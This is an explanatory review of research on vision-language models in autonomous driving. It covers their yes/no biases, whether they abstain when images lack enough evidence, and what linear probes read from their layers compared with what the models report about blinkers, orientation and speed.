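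In another example, the researchers simulated water on the camera lenses and asked which objects mattered for driving. Qwen2-VL listed vehicles, traffic lights and pedestrians, although no traffic lights or pedestrians were visible in the images. The scene did contain a red light and a cyclist, so a stock answer was nearly correct. The grader gave the answer 60 points, 25 of them for clarity and grammar.

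A driving test is much harder to pass this way. *AppleVLM* (2026) reports how a VLM-based driving system performs when some of its inputs are missing. Its driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions, was 59.2 with all inputs and 2.6 with language alone. But its infraction score fell only from 0.89 to 0.80, since a car that completes 3% of its route has few opportunities to break a rule. A measure that counts only infractions could therefore give a high score to a system that completes almost none of its route.

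### Leaning towards yes or no

Yes/no questions make it easier to measure a habit. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) asked six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters 26,788 yes/no questions about 520 images. Most questions ask for a driver's judgement, such as whether to turn on the headlights. A program worked out the correct answers from existing annotations of the weather, the time of day, the traffic lights and the objects in view.

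The next table shows the results for questions about driving in bad weather, with clear scenes for comparison. The last column is accuracy when the correct answer is "yes" minus accuracy when it is "no".

| Model | Overall | Correct answer "yes" | Correct answer "no" | Lean towards "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moondream 2B | 60.1% | 76.0% | 46.5% | +29.5 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 66.7% | 67.8% | 65.8% | +2.0 |
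| SmolVLM 2.2B | 66.7% | 43.8% | 85.8% | −42.0 |
| InternVL3 8B | 75.8% | 85.8% | 67.4% | +18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 76.2% | 72.8% | 79.0% | −6.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 78.3% | 74.5% | 81.5% | −7.0 |

PaliGemma and SmolVLM have the same overall accuracy, but SmolVLM missed more than half of the cases where the correct answer was "yes". Moondream had the opposite problem, often answering "yes" when the correct answer was "no". These figures imply that "yes" was correct for about 46% of the questions, and that Moondream answered "yes" about 64% of the time and SmolVLM about 28%. When asked whether there is a hazard, Moondream will raise many false alarms and SmolVLM will miss real dangers.

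A model's bias towards "yes" or "no" can change with the questions. On a second set, about junctions, Moondream's bias towards "yes" grew, SmolVLM's bias towards "no" shrank to 3.2 points, and InternVL3 went from favouring "yes" to slightly favouring "no". A third set used nuScenes images and asked where other road users were, what they would do and how the ego vehicle should respond. SmolVLM and InternVL3 both scored 72.1%. Judging by the models' separate scores for the two answers, "no" was correct about three quarters of the time, so a model that always answered "no" would have matched or beaten all of them except Qwen2.5-VL, which scored 78.8%.

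All six models were more accurate at night than on clear days. Gangisetty and colleagues attribute this to a habit of answering "yes", which is usually correct at night for questions about headlights or slowing down. That explanation fits Moondream, which scored 80.2% at night and 36.6% on clear days, but not SmolVLM, which leans towards "no" and also did better at night. Darkness is easy to see, which may be part of the reason.

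### The same street in fog, rain and snow

The researchers made foggy, rainy and snowy versions of 24 clear scenes to test whether the models respond to the weather itself. On average, the models changed their answer in 29% of comparisons with the original. Moondream did so in 13% and PaliGemma, the most responsive, in 39%.

Gangisetty and colleagues interpret these low rates as poor visual grounding, but the rates are difficult to interpret on their own because they count every changed answer, right or wrong. Fog should change the answer about whether headlights are needed, but not about whether the traffic light is red, so a perfect model would not score 100%. A model that changed its answers at random could also look responsive. PaliGemma changed its answers more often than Qwen2.5-VL but was almost ten points less accurate on the weather questions overall. Accuracy on the pairs where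 the correct answer changes would be more useful.

The artificial weather might also have been unconvincing. The researchers simulated how fog and rain degrade an image, but they made the snow with an image generator, which may have changed other details. Snow also had the least effect on the answers. DriveBench provides some indirect evidence that artificial weather can be convincing, because most of its models could name it when asked. Real photographs provide stronger evidence. Moondream was right 67.4% of the time in real snow and 36.6% on real clear days, so it often gave bad-weather answers in good weather.

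### Questions with "not" in them

The researchers also reworded each question in two ways that kept its meaning and one that reversed it. On the weather questions, the models gave consistent answers to between 79% and 87% of the rewordings. On the reversed questions, five of the six models scored between 37% and 52%, and the sixth, Qwen2.5-VL, scored 73.4%. Guessing would score 50%.

A score near 50% could mean that a model was guessing or that it sometimes ignored the "not". A model that always ignored it would get a reversed question right exactly when it got the original wrong. Moondream got 60.1% of the originals right, so it would have scored 39.9% on the reversed questions this way. It actually scored 36.6%, so the word seems to have had hardly any effect on its answers. LLaVA-OneVision would have scored 21.7% by always ignoring the word but scored 44.2%, so the word did affect some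 of its answers.

Negative questions can confuse people too, because "no" is often an unclear reply to "Should the driver not stop?". This may account for some of the errors. Qwen2.5-VL's score suggests that most of the weather questions were clear enough, but it scored only 56.8% on the nuScenes set, which was still the best result of the six.

### When caution is the right answer

Gangisetty and colleagues report that models given blank images often still made confident recommendations, although they sometimes refused to answer. The prompt required a yes or a no, so the models had no proper way to report that the image was blank.

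A cautious answer may also be correct. If the cameras fail, the vehicle should slow down, so a model that recommends slowing down without an image is giving good advice. But the same advice is wrong when the road ahead is clear, because unnecessary braking can cause a rear-end collision. And if the model gives the same advice for a pedestrian ahead and a broken camera, the planner can't tell which it is facing, though the two call for different responses. Many of the habits in these tests are not cautious, either. Assuming that a turning car is "going ahead" is risky, and so is SmolVLM's tendency to answer "no" when asked whether to slow down.

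A fairer test would allow "cannot tell" as an answer. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) does this with a benchmark called DriveAnswer. Each question comes with two sets of real, undamaged nuScenes images, one with enough information to justify the answer and one missing something essential. For example, the model may be asked whether a car is moving, first with several frames and then with only one. It passes only if it answers correctly with the sufficient set and abstains with the other.

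In about 60% of the cases with too little evidence, everything the question mentions is still visible, so the model can't rely on missing objects to decide when to abstain. A reviewer checked 120 questions and agreed that the reduced images were insufficient for 117 of them.

The main test has 2,830 questions, which the researchers put to five models without fine-tuning them.

| Model | Correct with enough evidence | Abstained without it | Both |
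|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 67.31% | 69.47% | 44.35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.81% | 49.26% | 17.42% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 55.44% | 44.06% | 13.71% |
| Molmo2-ER | 53.64% | 41.02% | 14.13% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 39.47% | 29.33% | 8.62% |

The most revealing results came from questions about whether something was moving. Every model except Gemma answered at least 95% of these questions even when it had too little evidence, and Gemma answered 55%. Qwen3-VL was right 83% of the time when it had enough frames, but it almost never abstained when it had too few. Some of these guesses would be reasonable, since an empty car at the kerb is probably parked. But a vehicle that treats such a guess as an observation may not be ready when the car pulls out.

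Nguyen and colleagues also asked the models to draw a box around each object that the answer depended on. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the reference box was at least half of the area the two covered together. Gemma passed both the answering test and the box test on 21.55% of the questions, and Qwen3-VL on 7.49%. The other three models scored almost zero, although they usually identified correctly whether the object was present, so the coordinates may have been the only problem. The researchers requested the boxes separately from the answers, so a correct box does not prove that the model used that part of the image to answer. The 44.35% is therefore a better measure of whether Gemma recognizes when the image gives it enough information.

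When the researchers removed all the images but kept the option to abstain, Gemma abstained on 96% of the questions it could have answered with them. This contrasts with GPT-4o's behaviour on DriveBench. The models and questions differ, but the contrast suggests that forced choices cause some of the confident answers to blank images. Gemma found partial evidence harder to recognise, and answered 30% of the questions when it had some images but not enough.

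The researchers also included a small set of 161 questions on whether to proceed, slow down or stop. When the evidence was insufficient, four of the five models never abstained and the fifth abstained 2.5% of the time. The argument for a cautious default is strongest here, because a moving vehicle has to do something. "Slow" was the correct action in 124 of the 161 cases, so always choosing it would be right 77% of the time with full evidence, but wrong in all 27 cases where the vehicle should have stopped.

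Fine-tuning on examples of both kinds raised Gemma's success on the main test from 44% to 81%, and it answered without enough evidence in only 0.4% of cases. This suggests that its earlier answers were largely a habit that training can change. But because the input states the camera and time of each image, the model may have learned to abstain whenever a question about movement comes with a single time step, without looking at the image. Nguyen and colleagues ran their no-image test on Gemma before fine-tuning, so it can't rule this out.

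Most of the models in these studies are small. Those in DriveAnswer have at most about 12 billion parameters, and none of the three benchmarks includes a frontier model from 2026, so larger current models may behave differently. DriveBench did include larger models from 2024, and size did not consistently help. Qwen2-VL-72B lost 36.5 points on the movement questions without images and the 7B version lost 2.5, although the two were almost equally accurate with images. GPT-4o depended on the images as little as some of the smallest models did. Small models still matter for vehicles, because an on-board computer may not be able to run anything larger.

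## Which features of a scene are recorded inside the model?

A wrong answer doesn't show where in the model the relevant information was lost or ignored. To find out, Theodoridis and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) compared the answers of small VLMs with what linear probes could read from every layer of the same models.

They chose models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, to suit a vehicle's on-board computer. Theodoridis, Brophy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* that a model with 78 billion parameters needs about 156 GB of memory just to load. The largest version of Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a common computer for self-driving vehicles, has 64 GB for everything it runs.

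The probing study covers six models. Three are general-purpose: Ovis2.5-2B, InternVL3.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-2B. Two are versions of VST-3B, a model trained for spatial reasoning, taken before and after a stage of reinforcement learning (training by reward). The sixth, DriveFusionQA, is fine-tuned for driving.

### Images that differ in one feature

In the CARLA simulator, the researchers made two sets of images for each of four features:

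- **Presence:** whether there is a pedestrian ahead, or a traffic barrel.
- **Count:** how many pedestrians or barrels there are, from zero to four.
- **Spatial relationship:** which of a truck's two blinkers is on, or which side of the road a pedestrian is walking on.
- **Orientation:** whether a pedestrian, or a bicycle, is heading left or right.

Nothing else in a scene changes, so a probe can't learn, for example, that pedestrians tend to appear near crossings. Every answer is also equally common. The researchers repeated each scene with the object 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 m away, but the side-of-the-road images start at 10 m.

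They trained a separate probe for each model, layer, feature and distance, usually on 400 images per answer from eight CARLA maps. They tested each probe on 50 images per answer from a map not used for training. A two-way question therefore has 100 test images, so a probe that scores 65% could have a true accuracy of about 55%.

The full activations for all these images would have taken too much storage, so Theodoridis and colleagues compressed them. Their main method averages the activations of all the image patches, which loses the position of a lit blinker unless the encoder has recorded "left blinker" in the patches themselves. They call a feature explicitly encoded if a probe can read it from this average. If the probe succeeds only when they average the left and right parts of the image separately, they call the feature implicitly encoded in the spatial layout.

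In the language model, they also used the activation of the last token in the prompt, because the model predicts the first word of its answer from that activation.

### What the probes could read

The table gives the range across the six models with the object at its closest distance. The encoder probes use the average over all patches. The language-model probes use only the last token, so they use the same activations that the model uses to produce its answer.

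| Feature | Chance | Probe, last encoder layer | Probe, last language-model layer | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | 50% | 93.1–99.8% | 94.8–100% | 87.0–100% |
| Barrel present | 50% | 93.8–99.1% | 99.6–100% | 82.0–100% |
| Number of pedestrians | 20% | 61.3–74.4% | 82.2–88.9% | 75.8–86.5% |
| Number of barrels | 20% | 73.8–94.6% | 96.1–98.4% | 74.2–90.5% |
| Which blinker is on | 50% | 52.8–57.7% | 89.2–100% | 50.0–100% |
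| Pedestrian's side of the road | 50% | 62.6–73.6% | 97.9–100% | 63.0–100% |
| Pedestrian's heading | 50% | 56.2–70.8% | 60.5–66.7% | 45.0–53.0% |
| Bicycle's heading | 50% | 70.1–86.2% | 75.0–87.0% | 38.0–50.0% |

An object's presence is the easiest feature to read. Probes on the first few encoder layers do no better than chance, which suggests that a linear formula can't find a pedestrian in anything close to raw pixels. By the middle to late layers of the encoder, accuracy is nearly perfect at distances of 5 to 20 m, and it stays high throughout the language model.

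The accuracy of reading counts from the model rises in the encoder, levels off, and rises again in the middle of the language model. For Ovis2.5 with pedestrians at 10 m, it rose from 0.68 to 0.88 between layers 12 and 16 of the language model, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Barrels were slightly easier to count than pedestrians, probably because the barrels stood in a neat row while the pedestrians sometimes overlapped.

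The side of the lit blinker becomes explicit only in the language model. On the same scale, probes on the patch average stayed close to 0 throughout the encoder, then jumped from about 0.1 to 0.9 within one or two middle layers of the language model. When the researchers averaged the left and right regions separately, encoder probes at 5 m reached about 0.85 for Ovis2.5 and 0.73 for Qwen3-VL. So the encoder had kept the positions of the lit and unlit lamps, and the language model, which also receives the question, used them to form an explicit "left" or "right". The pedestrian's side of the road followed a similar pattern but was already partly explicit in the encoder.

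Orientation shows no such jump in the language model. When the researchers kept the left and right regions separate, a pedestrian's heading at 5 m was partly readable in the middle encoder layers, mainly in Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL, but became harder to read in later layers. In InternVL3.5, much of the loss happened in the projector. A bicycle's heading was easier to read, perhaps because a bicycle takes up more of the image.

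A probe can succeed by picking up some quirk of the images rather than the feature itself. To check for this, the researchers compared the weights of the last-layer probes. If "something is present" has its own direction in the activations, the pedestrian probe and the barrel probe should have similar weights. They did, and so did the other pairs except orientation, although the similarity was much weaker for presence and spatial relationship in InternVL3.5. The two orientation probes had a cosine similarity of at most 0.20, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. So the bicycle orientation probe, though fairly accurate, was probably not detecting a general code for "facing left".

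The specialised models showed the same patterns as the general ones. Training DriveFusionQA on driving did not make a pedestrian's heading easier to read from the model.

### How distance affects the result

The probes could read less from the activations as objects got further away, and some features became unreadable at much shorter distances than others. The probes detected an object's presence almost perfectly up to 20 m and less reliably from 30 to 50 m. From 20 m on, the blinker was largely unreadable, and probes for the bicycle's heading were close to chance. The pedestrian's side of the road remained readable at longer distances.

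A probe can read which way a bicycle is heading only within twenty metres, which is too close for a vehicle travelling at 54 km/h to stop before reaching it. Braking at 5 m/s², the vehicle needs 22.5 m to stop, not counting reaction time.

Objects look smaller at a distance, which explains much of the decline. In a 1920 by 1080 image, a pedestrian at 30 m fills a box of 49 by 92 pixels and a barrel fills one of 34 by 43, which is consistent with the finding that distant barrels were harder to detect. At 50 m, the pedestrian's box would be about 29 by 55 pixels, less than 0.1% of the image.

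Theodoridis and colleagues conclude that the encoder is the main bottleneck at long range, because the gap between near and far objects first appears there. Their compression may exaggerate this, because averaging all the patches could hide a clear signal from a distant pedestrian who affects only a few of them. In Ovis2.5, the chance-corrected accuracy for a pedestrian at 50 m rose by 32% between the first and last layers of the language model. The language model gets information about the image only from the encoder, so whatever became readable later must already have been in the encoder's output in some form.

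The models' verbal answers also get worse with distance. In the 2025 study, Theodoridis and colleagues asked nine earlier small models simple questions, and accuracy on whether a pedestrian was present fell almost linearly with distance. People remained accurate on the simulated version of this question even at long range, though only 23 took part. When the models failed to detect someone far away, they tended to answer "no" or "zero", but they were almost always right on simulated images without a pedestrian. Their errors were therefore mostly missed pedestrians, which are more dangerous for a car than false alarms.

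### Perceptual and cognitive failure

Theodoridis and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure by comparing the last two columns of the table. In a perceptual failure, a probe can't read the feature from the model's last layer, and the model answers wrongly. In a cognitive failure, the probe can read the feature, but the model still answers wrongly. These labels describe where the information stops and don't imply that the model perceives or thinks as a person does.

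InternVL3.5's answers about the truck at 5 m are a clear case of cognitive failure. The probe identified the lit blinker 99.9% of the time, and the model was right 50% of the time, which is what it would score by giving the same answer to every image. This is possible because the model's last step is itself a linear formula. It gives each word in its vocabulary a score,

score(word) = w_word · h

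where h is the last token's activation and w_word is a list of weights fixed in training. "Left" scores higher than "right" when

(w_left − w_right) · h > 0

The probe applies the same kind of formula to the same h, but with weights fitted to labelled pictures of blinkers. Since the probe succeeds, h must differ consistently between the two kinds of image. The model's own weights either do not respond to that difference or give it too little influence to change the answer.

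Ovis2.5's difficulty in recognizing a pedestrian's heading is an example of perceptual failure. With the pedestrian 5 m away, the model answered correctly 50% of the time, and the probe on its last layer reached only 64.9%. No choice of weights in the final formula could do much better, because the layer contains too little of the information in linear form. The failure also occurs with real images. In the 2025 study, all ten models scored between 48.0% and 51.6% on the direction a person was walking in nuScenes images, while people scored 92%. The ten included InternVL3-78B, so using a much larger model did not solve the problem.

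If the information is readable at the last layer, developers need to train the model to connect its activations to the right words, rather than improve the camera or encoder. A comparison of two versions of VST suggests that this can work. VST was right about the blinker 58% of the time before reinforcement learning and 81% afterwards. The probe's accuracy rose only from 98.1% to 99.7%, so the gain came almost entirely from better use of information that was already readable.

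Theodoridis and colleagues suggest improving the vision encoder to address perceptual failures. That makes sense for a blinker 20 m away, which was hard to read even in the encoder. It may not help with the pedestrian at 5 m, whose heading was partly readable in the encoder but less readable later in the model. They identify the language model as the main bottleneck for orientation at short range. "Perceptual failure" therefore covers losses anywhere before the last layer, and developers would need the layer-by-layer results to know which component to change.

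The researchers expect both failures to have the same effect on driving, since the model gets the task wrong either way. This is true if a planner acts on the model's words. But a separate action decoder works from the activations, so it might use information about a blinker that the model reports wrongly, if it has learned to. Whether such decoders do use what probes find is a separate question, but they could not use information missing from the activations they receive.

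### How much the gap between probe and answer proves

Researchers had already seen such gaps outside driving. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) tested the encoders of two open models on simple geometric tasks, such as telling whether two circles overlap, and found that probes on the encoders were much more accurate than the models' answers.

Cognitive failure also occurs in larger models. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian et al., 2026) tested ten VLMs with up to 72 billion parameters on pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana. Probes on early layers could read the pictured colour almost as well when the model answered "yellow" as when it answered "blue". Larger models made this mistake less often. InternVL2 favoured the pictured colour over the usual one in 58% of cases with 8 billion parameters and in 87% with 26 billion.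 InternVL3.5's failure on blinkers may have a different cause, since a lit blinker has no usual side the way a banana has a usual colour.

One possible cause is that several tokens split the probability of the same answer. The models in the driving study have vocabularies of about 150,000 tokens, including fragments such as "tw" that can take probability away from "two". Theodoridis and colleagues fitted a classifier to the scores of all the tokens and forced it to use only a few. In some cases, such as InternVL3.5's counts of barrels, the classifier closed or greatly reduced the gap by using tokens related to the possible answers. In others, it found no useful tokens or used ones unrelated to the question.

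The comparison also favours the probe, which was trained on hundreds of labelled CARLA images, while the model had to answer without examples. That training may explain some of the gap. The method of questioning can also determine whether a model appears to have a severe cognitive failure or none. Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL identified the blinker correctly every time when the prompt listed the possible answers and asked for a single word. When the researchers asked the plain question and compared the probabilities of "left" and "right", the two models scored 50% and 52%.

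### What the probes may have missed

The language model recovered blinker information that probes on the encoder's patch average could barely read, so information that is not linearly encoded can still be present. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) cautions that the same applies to its own probes on averaged features. It retrains each probe 1,000 times on shuffled answers to measure what score the probe can reach by chance, and treats scores near that level as evidence of limited recovery rather than missing information.

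Results from uncompressed activations support this caution. In *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026) rotated pictures, or objects within them, in steps of one degree and fitted linear regressions to the full encoder output of four VLMs. The regressions estimated the angle with an average error of less than 3°, although the models failed at the task. The information was spread across tens of thousands of numbers, so averaging over patches could easily lose it.

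However, the test was easy for the regressions. Each was trained on most of the rotated copies of one picture and tested on the rest, so almost every test angle was within a degree or two of a training angle. A regression on the raw pixels might do well under those conditions. The regressions also measured how far a picture had been turned, which is different from telling whether a pedestrian is walking left or right. The result makes it less likely that encoders discard orientation altogether, but it does not show that they represent which way a pedestrian is heading.

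The simulated scenes are another limitation. CARLA's textures and objects are simpler and more uniform than real ones, and the researchers avoided night-time in every set except the blinkers. They tested the 5 m pedestrian probes on real images from nuScenes without retraining. Accuracy was 81.5% to 97.6% for presence (168 images) and 61.5% to 90.4% for count (52 images). The count result is encouraging, given how different the images are. The presence result is harder to judge because the study describes all the images as showing pedestrians, in which case a probe that always answered "present" would score 100%. The researchers did not use nuScenes to test the probes for spatial relationship or orientation, the features the models had most trouble with.

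All the images are also stills, so the probes test whether a model records how a scene is arranged, not how it moves. The only cue to a pedestrian's heading is the way the body faces, and a person standing at the kerb looks much the same as one about to step off it.

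## Is speed recorded inside the model, and can the model report it?

In September 2026, Winter and colleagues published a study that compares probes with verbal answers for speed, using short sequences of video frames instead of still images. They asked the models for three speeds:

- **Marked vehicle:** how fast is the vehicle in the green box moving now?
- **Current ego speed:** how fast is the ego vehicle moving now?
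- **Future ego speed:** how fast should the ego vehicle drive in the next few seconds?

They scored the last answer against the human driver's speed three seconds later, so a sensible answer can count as wrong if the driver made a different but equally sensible choice.

The footage comes from *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of 1,000 annotated 20-second scenes. Winter and colleagues' test scenes yielded 4,429 to 5,419 samples per question. Consecutive samples from the same scene are half a second apart and show nearly the same thing, so a difference of a point or two between models means little.

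They tested ten open VLMs with about 4 to 8 billion parameters, including two Cosmos-Reason models that Nvidia trained for physical reasoning. They also ran some of the tests on Alpamayo-1.5, Nvidia's VLA for driving. Each model received the current front-camera frame, either alone or with the four frames before it. LLaVA-1.5 accepts only one image, so it received only the current frame. The prompt gave the order and spacing of the frames. The models answered with a class (stopped, slow or above 18 km/h), a choice between stopped and moving, or a number in km/h.

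### What the models answered

The table compares the lowest average error (in km/h) among the ten VLMs with the errors of two simple rules that ignore the video.

| Mean absolute error, km/h | Marked vehicle | Ego vehicle now | Ego vehicle in 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best verbal answers | 10.5 | 10.2 | 10.6 |
| Always guessing the median | 11.7 | 10.5 | 10.7 |
| Assuming the speed will not change | – | – | 4.1 |

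Most models did worse than a constant guess, and the best barely beat it. With five frames, only two of nine models beat the constant on current ego speed, and only one did on future speed. A baseline that assumes speed will not change had a low error, which shows how much of future speed can be predicted from current speed. However, this baseline uses the true current speed, which the models didn't have.

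However, badly calibrated answers can still contain information. For three of the models, Winter and colleagues also measured rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts all the samples in the right order of speed and 0 if its order is unrelated to the true one. The verbal answers on current ego speed scored between 0.30 and 0.58. A constant guess would not order the samples at all, so these models were responding to speed to some extent.

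When asked for the current ego speed in km/h, eight of the nine models had a lower error with five frames than with one. Qwen3-VL's error fell from 19.0 to 10.4 km/h. The researchers conclude that extra frames gave no consistent benefit, which is true of the other two questions but not of this one. Some of the improvement may come from recognizing that the car was moving at all, rather than from measuring its motion. With a single frame, four models had almost identical errors, both on average and on a measure that gives large errors more weight. This would happen if they all gave the same number for nearly every image, and the size of the errors suggests that the number was zero.

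The results also depended on the question format. Cosmos-Reason2 did best at telling whether the ego vehicle was stopped or moving, with a macro-F1 of 76.6% from five frames (chance is 50%). MiniCPM-V scored highest of all the models when choosing among three classes for current ego speed, with 44.9% (chance is 33.3%). On the simpler choice between stopped and moving, it scored 14.2%, the same as a model that always answers "stopped".

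Winter and colleagues compared each model's speed class with its estimate in km/h for the same frames. The two answers clearly contradicted each other in 15.6% of cases with five frames and 18.4% with one. For example, a model might answer "stopped" but estimate a speed of 18 km/h or more. Such contradictions should be rare if a model bases both answers on one internal estimate of speed.

### What the probes could read

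For six of the VLMs, Winter and colleagues compressed the activation of the prompt's last token to 128 numbers and fitted linear probes to them. The next table compares the last-layer probes with the models' verbal answers, using five frames and three speed classes. It also includes Alpamayo-1.5, which chose from lettered options because it did not reliably follow the other models' answer format.

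| Macro-F1 (chance 33.3%) | Marked vehicle: probe | Answer | Ego now: probe | Answer | Ego in 3 s: probe | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason1 | 49.7% | 42.2% | 82.3% | 33.1% | 66.2% | 55.1% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 44.4% | 21.8% | 75.3% | 36.2% | 64.6% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 29.1% | 39.1% | 77.4% | 27.8% | 67.5% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | 41.1% | 30.5% | 77.3% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 51.4% |
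| LLaVA-Video | 42.5% | 14.2% | 74.1% | 25.3% | 64.8% | 14.1% |
| InternVL2.5 | 33.4% | 40.4% | 75.9% | 23.4% | 63.6% | 49.0% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 60.7% | 29.7% | 74.4% | 44.3% | 69.0% | 32.9% |

In every model, the probes estimated current ego speed far more accurately than the model's answers did. The researchers also tested Cosmos-Reason1, InternVL2.5 and Qwen3-VL in km/h. The probes' average error was 4.7 to 5.8 km/h, while the models' answers were off by 10.2 to 16.8 km/h. In the terms used for still images, this is a cognitive failure.

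The probes predicted current ego speed partly from cues other than motion. With only one frame, they scored between 55.8% and 62.3%, achieving more than half of the gain over chance that they reached with five frames. A busy junction and an open road suggest different speeds, and a probe trained on thousands of street scenes can learn these associations. The additional 13 to 23 points with five frames must come from information in the earlier frames, probably the movement of the scene between frames.

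As with still images, the comparison favours the probes because only they were trained on labelled samples. The gap also widens when a model keeps repeating one answer. LLaVA-Video scored 14.1% on future speed, the same as a model that always answers "slow", so its 51-point gap is weak evidence of how well it could report speed if it varied its answers.

In the Qwen and Cosmos models, ego speed was already readable at the end of the vision encoder. In InternVL2.5 and LLaVA-Video, more of the improvement in readability came inside the language model. Speed was often easiest to read at a layer before the last, so some of the information became harder to read on its way to the output.

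Sreeram and colleagues found a similar gap in their simulated clips, and also tested whether compressing the images for the language model loses the direction of motion. Small classifiers trained on MiniCPM-V 4.5's activations after compression separated forward from backward clips, left from right turns, and acceleration from deceleration with 97.5% to 100% accuracy, while the model's own answers were at chance on all three. The classifiers' accuracy at separating forward from backward clips fell from 98.8% before compression to 77.5% after it in VideoLLaMA2, but rose from near chance to 97.5% in Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL. These differences between models are less certain than the overall gap because each comparison used 80 test clips and several classifiers failed to learn anything.

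In Winter and colleagues' study, the probes' average error for future speed was 7.0 to 8.3 km/h. This accuracy does not require forecasting. A probe that read the current speed with an error of about 5 km/h and assumed no change would have an average error of at most 9 or 10 km/h, and less whenever the reading error and the error from assuming constant speed partly cancelled. Winter and colleagues also caution that the probes may be reading the current speed or the type of scene rather than a prediction.

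Although Alpamayo-1.5 was trained for driving, its answers about current ego speed still scored 30 points below its probe, which was about as accurate as the general models' probes. Its answers about future speed were at chance level. These answers show only what the model can put into words, since a separate part of it computes the trajectory. The scores may also be too high, because Nvidia trained the model on data derived from nuScenes. The other models may have seen nuScenes footage too, since their developers disclose only part of their training data. Such exposure is a poor explanation for the weak verbal answers, because it would be more likely to raise the scores than to lower them. It is a more serious problem for the probes, whose success on familiar footage might not carry over to new streets.

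### The speed of the other vehicle

Probes on the six general VLMs scored between 29.1% and 49.7% on the marked vehicle's speed, with two at or below chance. Winter and colleagues conclude that these models encode that vehicle's speed only weakly. Improving the models' ability to report what they encode would therefore help much less here than it would for ego speed.

Losing track of the vehicle seems unlikely to be the models' main problem, even though the green box marks it only in the current frame. When the researchers drew the box in all five frames, the average score changed by less than one point. The models also identified the type of vehicle in the box 74% of the time, although they were heavily biased towards "car".

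The researchers also tested whether asking the model about a vehicle makes that vehicle's speed easier to read from its activations. For each sample, they recorded the activations once after a question about the ego vehicle's speed and again after one about the marked vehicle's speed. They then fitted probes for both speeds to both sets of activations.

| Median macro-F1 of the probe | Ego speed | Marked vehicle's speed |
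|---|---|---|
| After a question about the ego vehicle | 76.3% | 52.5% |
| After a question about the marked vehicle | 68.3% | 39.2% |

The marked vehicle's speed was harder to read when the question was about that vehicle. Winter and colleagues suggest that the models organize motion around the ego vehicle, whose movement shifts the whole scene, providing a reference for all other motion. A simpler reason may be that vehicles in the same traffic tend to stop and move together, so a probe can estimate the other vehicle's speed from the ego speed. This estimate improves as the activations record ego speed more clearly. In that case, even the 52.5% would overstate how much the models record about the other vehicle itself.

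Alpamayo-1.5's probe reached 60.7% on the marked vehicle, well above the general models' probes. Training on driving could explain the gap, but the models differ in other ways, and Alpamayo-1.5 is the only one known to have trained on nuScenes data. Its answers were no better than the general models' answers, at 29.7%.

### Shuffling the frames

Winter and colleagues tested whether the six VLMs use the order of events by shuffling the four earlier frames and keeping the current frame last. Scores with ordered and shuffled frames were usually similar, and where five frames had improved on one, the gain often remained after shuffling. For Qwen3-VL, macro-F1 on current ego speed was 40.9% with the frames in order and 40.1% with them shuffled. On future speed, it was 51.4% in order and 51.3% shuffled. This agrees with Schäfer and colleagues' result from shuffling frames for the same model.

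The researchers describe this as treating the video as a "bag of frames". Ignoring frame order would be a serious weakness for some questions, but current speed is not the best test of it. A car at 54 km/h covers 30 m in two seconds, so the five frames show views from points up to 30 m apart, whatever their order. If the car is standing still, all five show the same view. A model could therefore estimate speed reasonably well from how much the frames differ, without using their order. This would explain why shuffling the frames lowered the score of Qwen3-VL's probe for current ego speed by less than one point, even though using five frames instead of one had raised it by 16 points.

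Frame order matters more for future speed. A car braking for a queue and one pulling away from it can pass through the same positions at the same speeds in reverse order, but they will do very different things next. The fact that shuffling the frames had no effect on the answers is therefore better evidence here that the model does not track how the scene develops. The probe results are less clear. When comparing ordered and shuffled frames, the study reports a score of 66.5% for ordered frames, five points above shuffled ones, but elsewhere it reports 61.8% for the same probe, which would leave almost no difference.

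Five frames from one camera, at two frames per second, also give the models little information about motion. Winter and colleagues acknowledge that a longer history, a higher frame rate or more cameras might provide more.

### Supplying the speed, true or false

In another set of tests, the researchers included the ego vehicle's speed in the prompt. This gives away the answer to questions about current ego speed, because the model only has to compare the number with the class boundaries, which are also in the prompt.

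The hint helped every model, but none got close to a perfect score. With five frames, Qwen3-VL rose from 40.9% to 82.0% and InternVL2.5 from 23.4% to 78.7%, while the older InternVL2 reached only 26.7%. Probes on the six models scored between 95.4% and 97.1% with one frame and the hint. A gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy therefore remains even when the speed is given as text, so part of the original gap must come from turning a known speed into the requested answer.

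The correct hint also improved nearly all the models' answers on future speed, to as much as 73.0% for InternVL2.5, but it helped little with the marked vehicle. Using single frames and answers in km/h, the researchers compared the models' estimates for the marked vehicle with the true speeds of that vehicle and the ego vehicle. Without the hint, the median rank correlation was 0.27 with the marked vehicle's speed and 0.29 with the ego vehicle's. With the hint, these rose to 0.32 and 0.77. The models had largely applied the ego vehicle's speed, which the hint gave them, to the marked vehicle.

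In the false-hint test, Winter and colleagues replaced the correct speed with one from a wrong class. For example, they might describe a car standing at a red light as driving at 40 km/h. The median macro-F1 of the six models fell to 11% on current speed and 19% on future speed, both far below the 33.3% expected from random answers.

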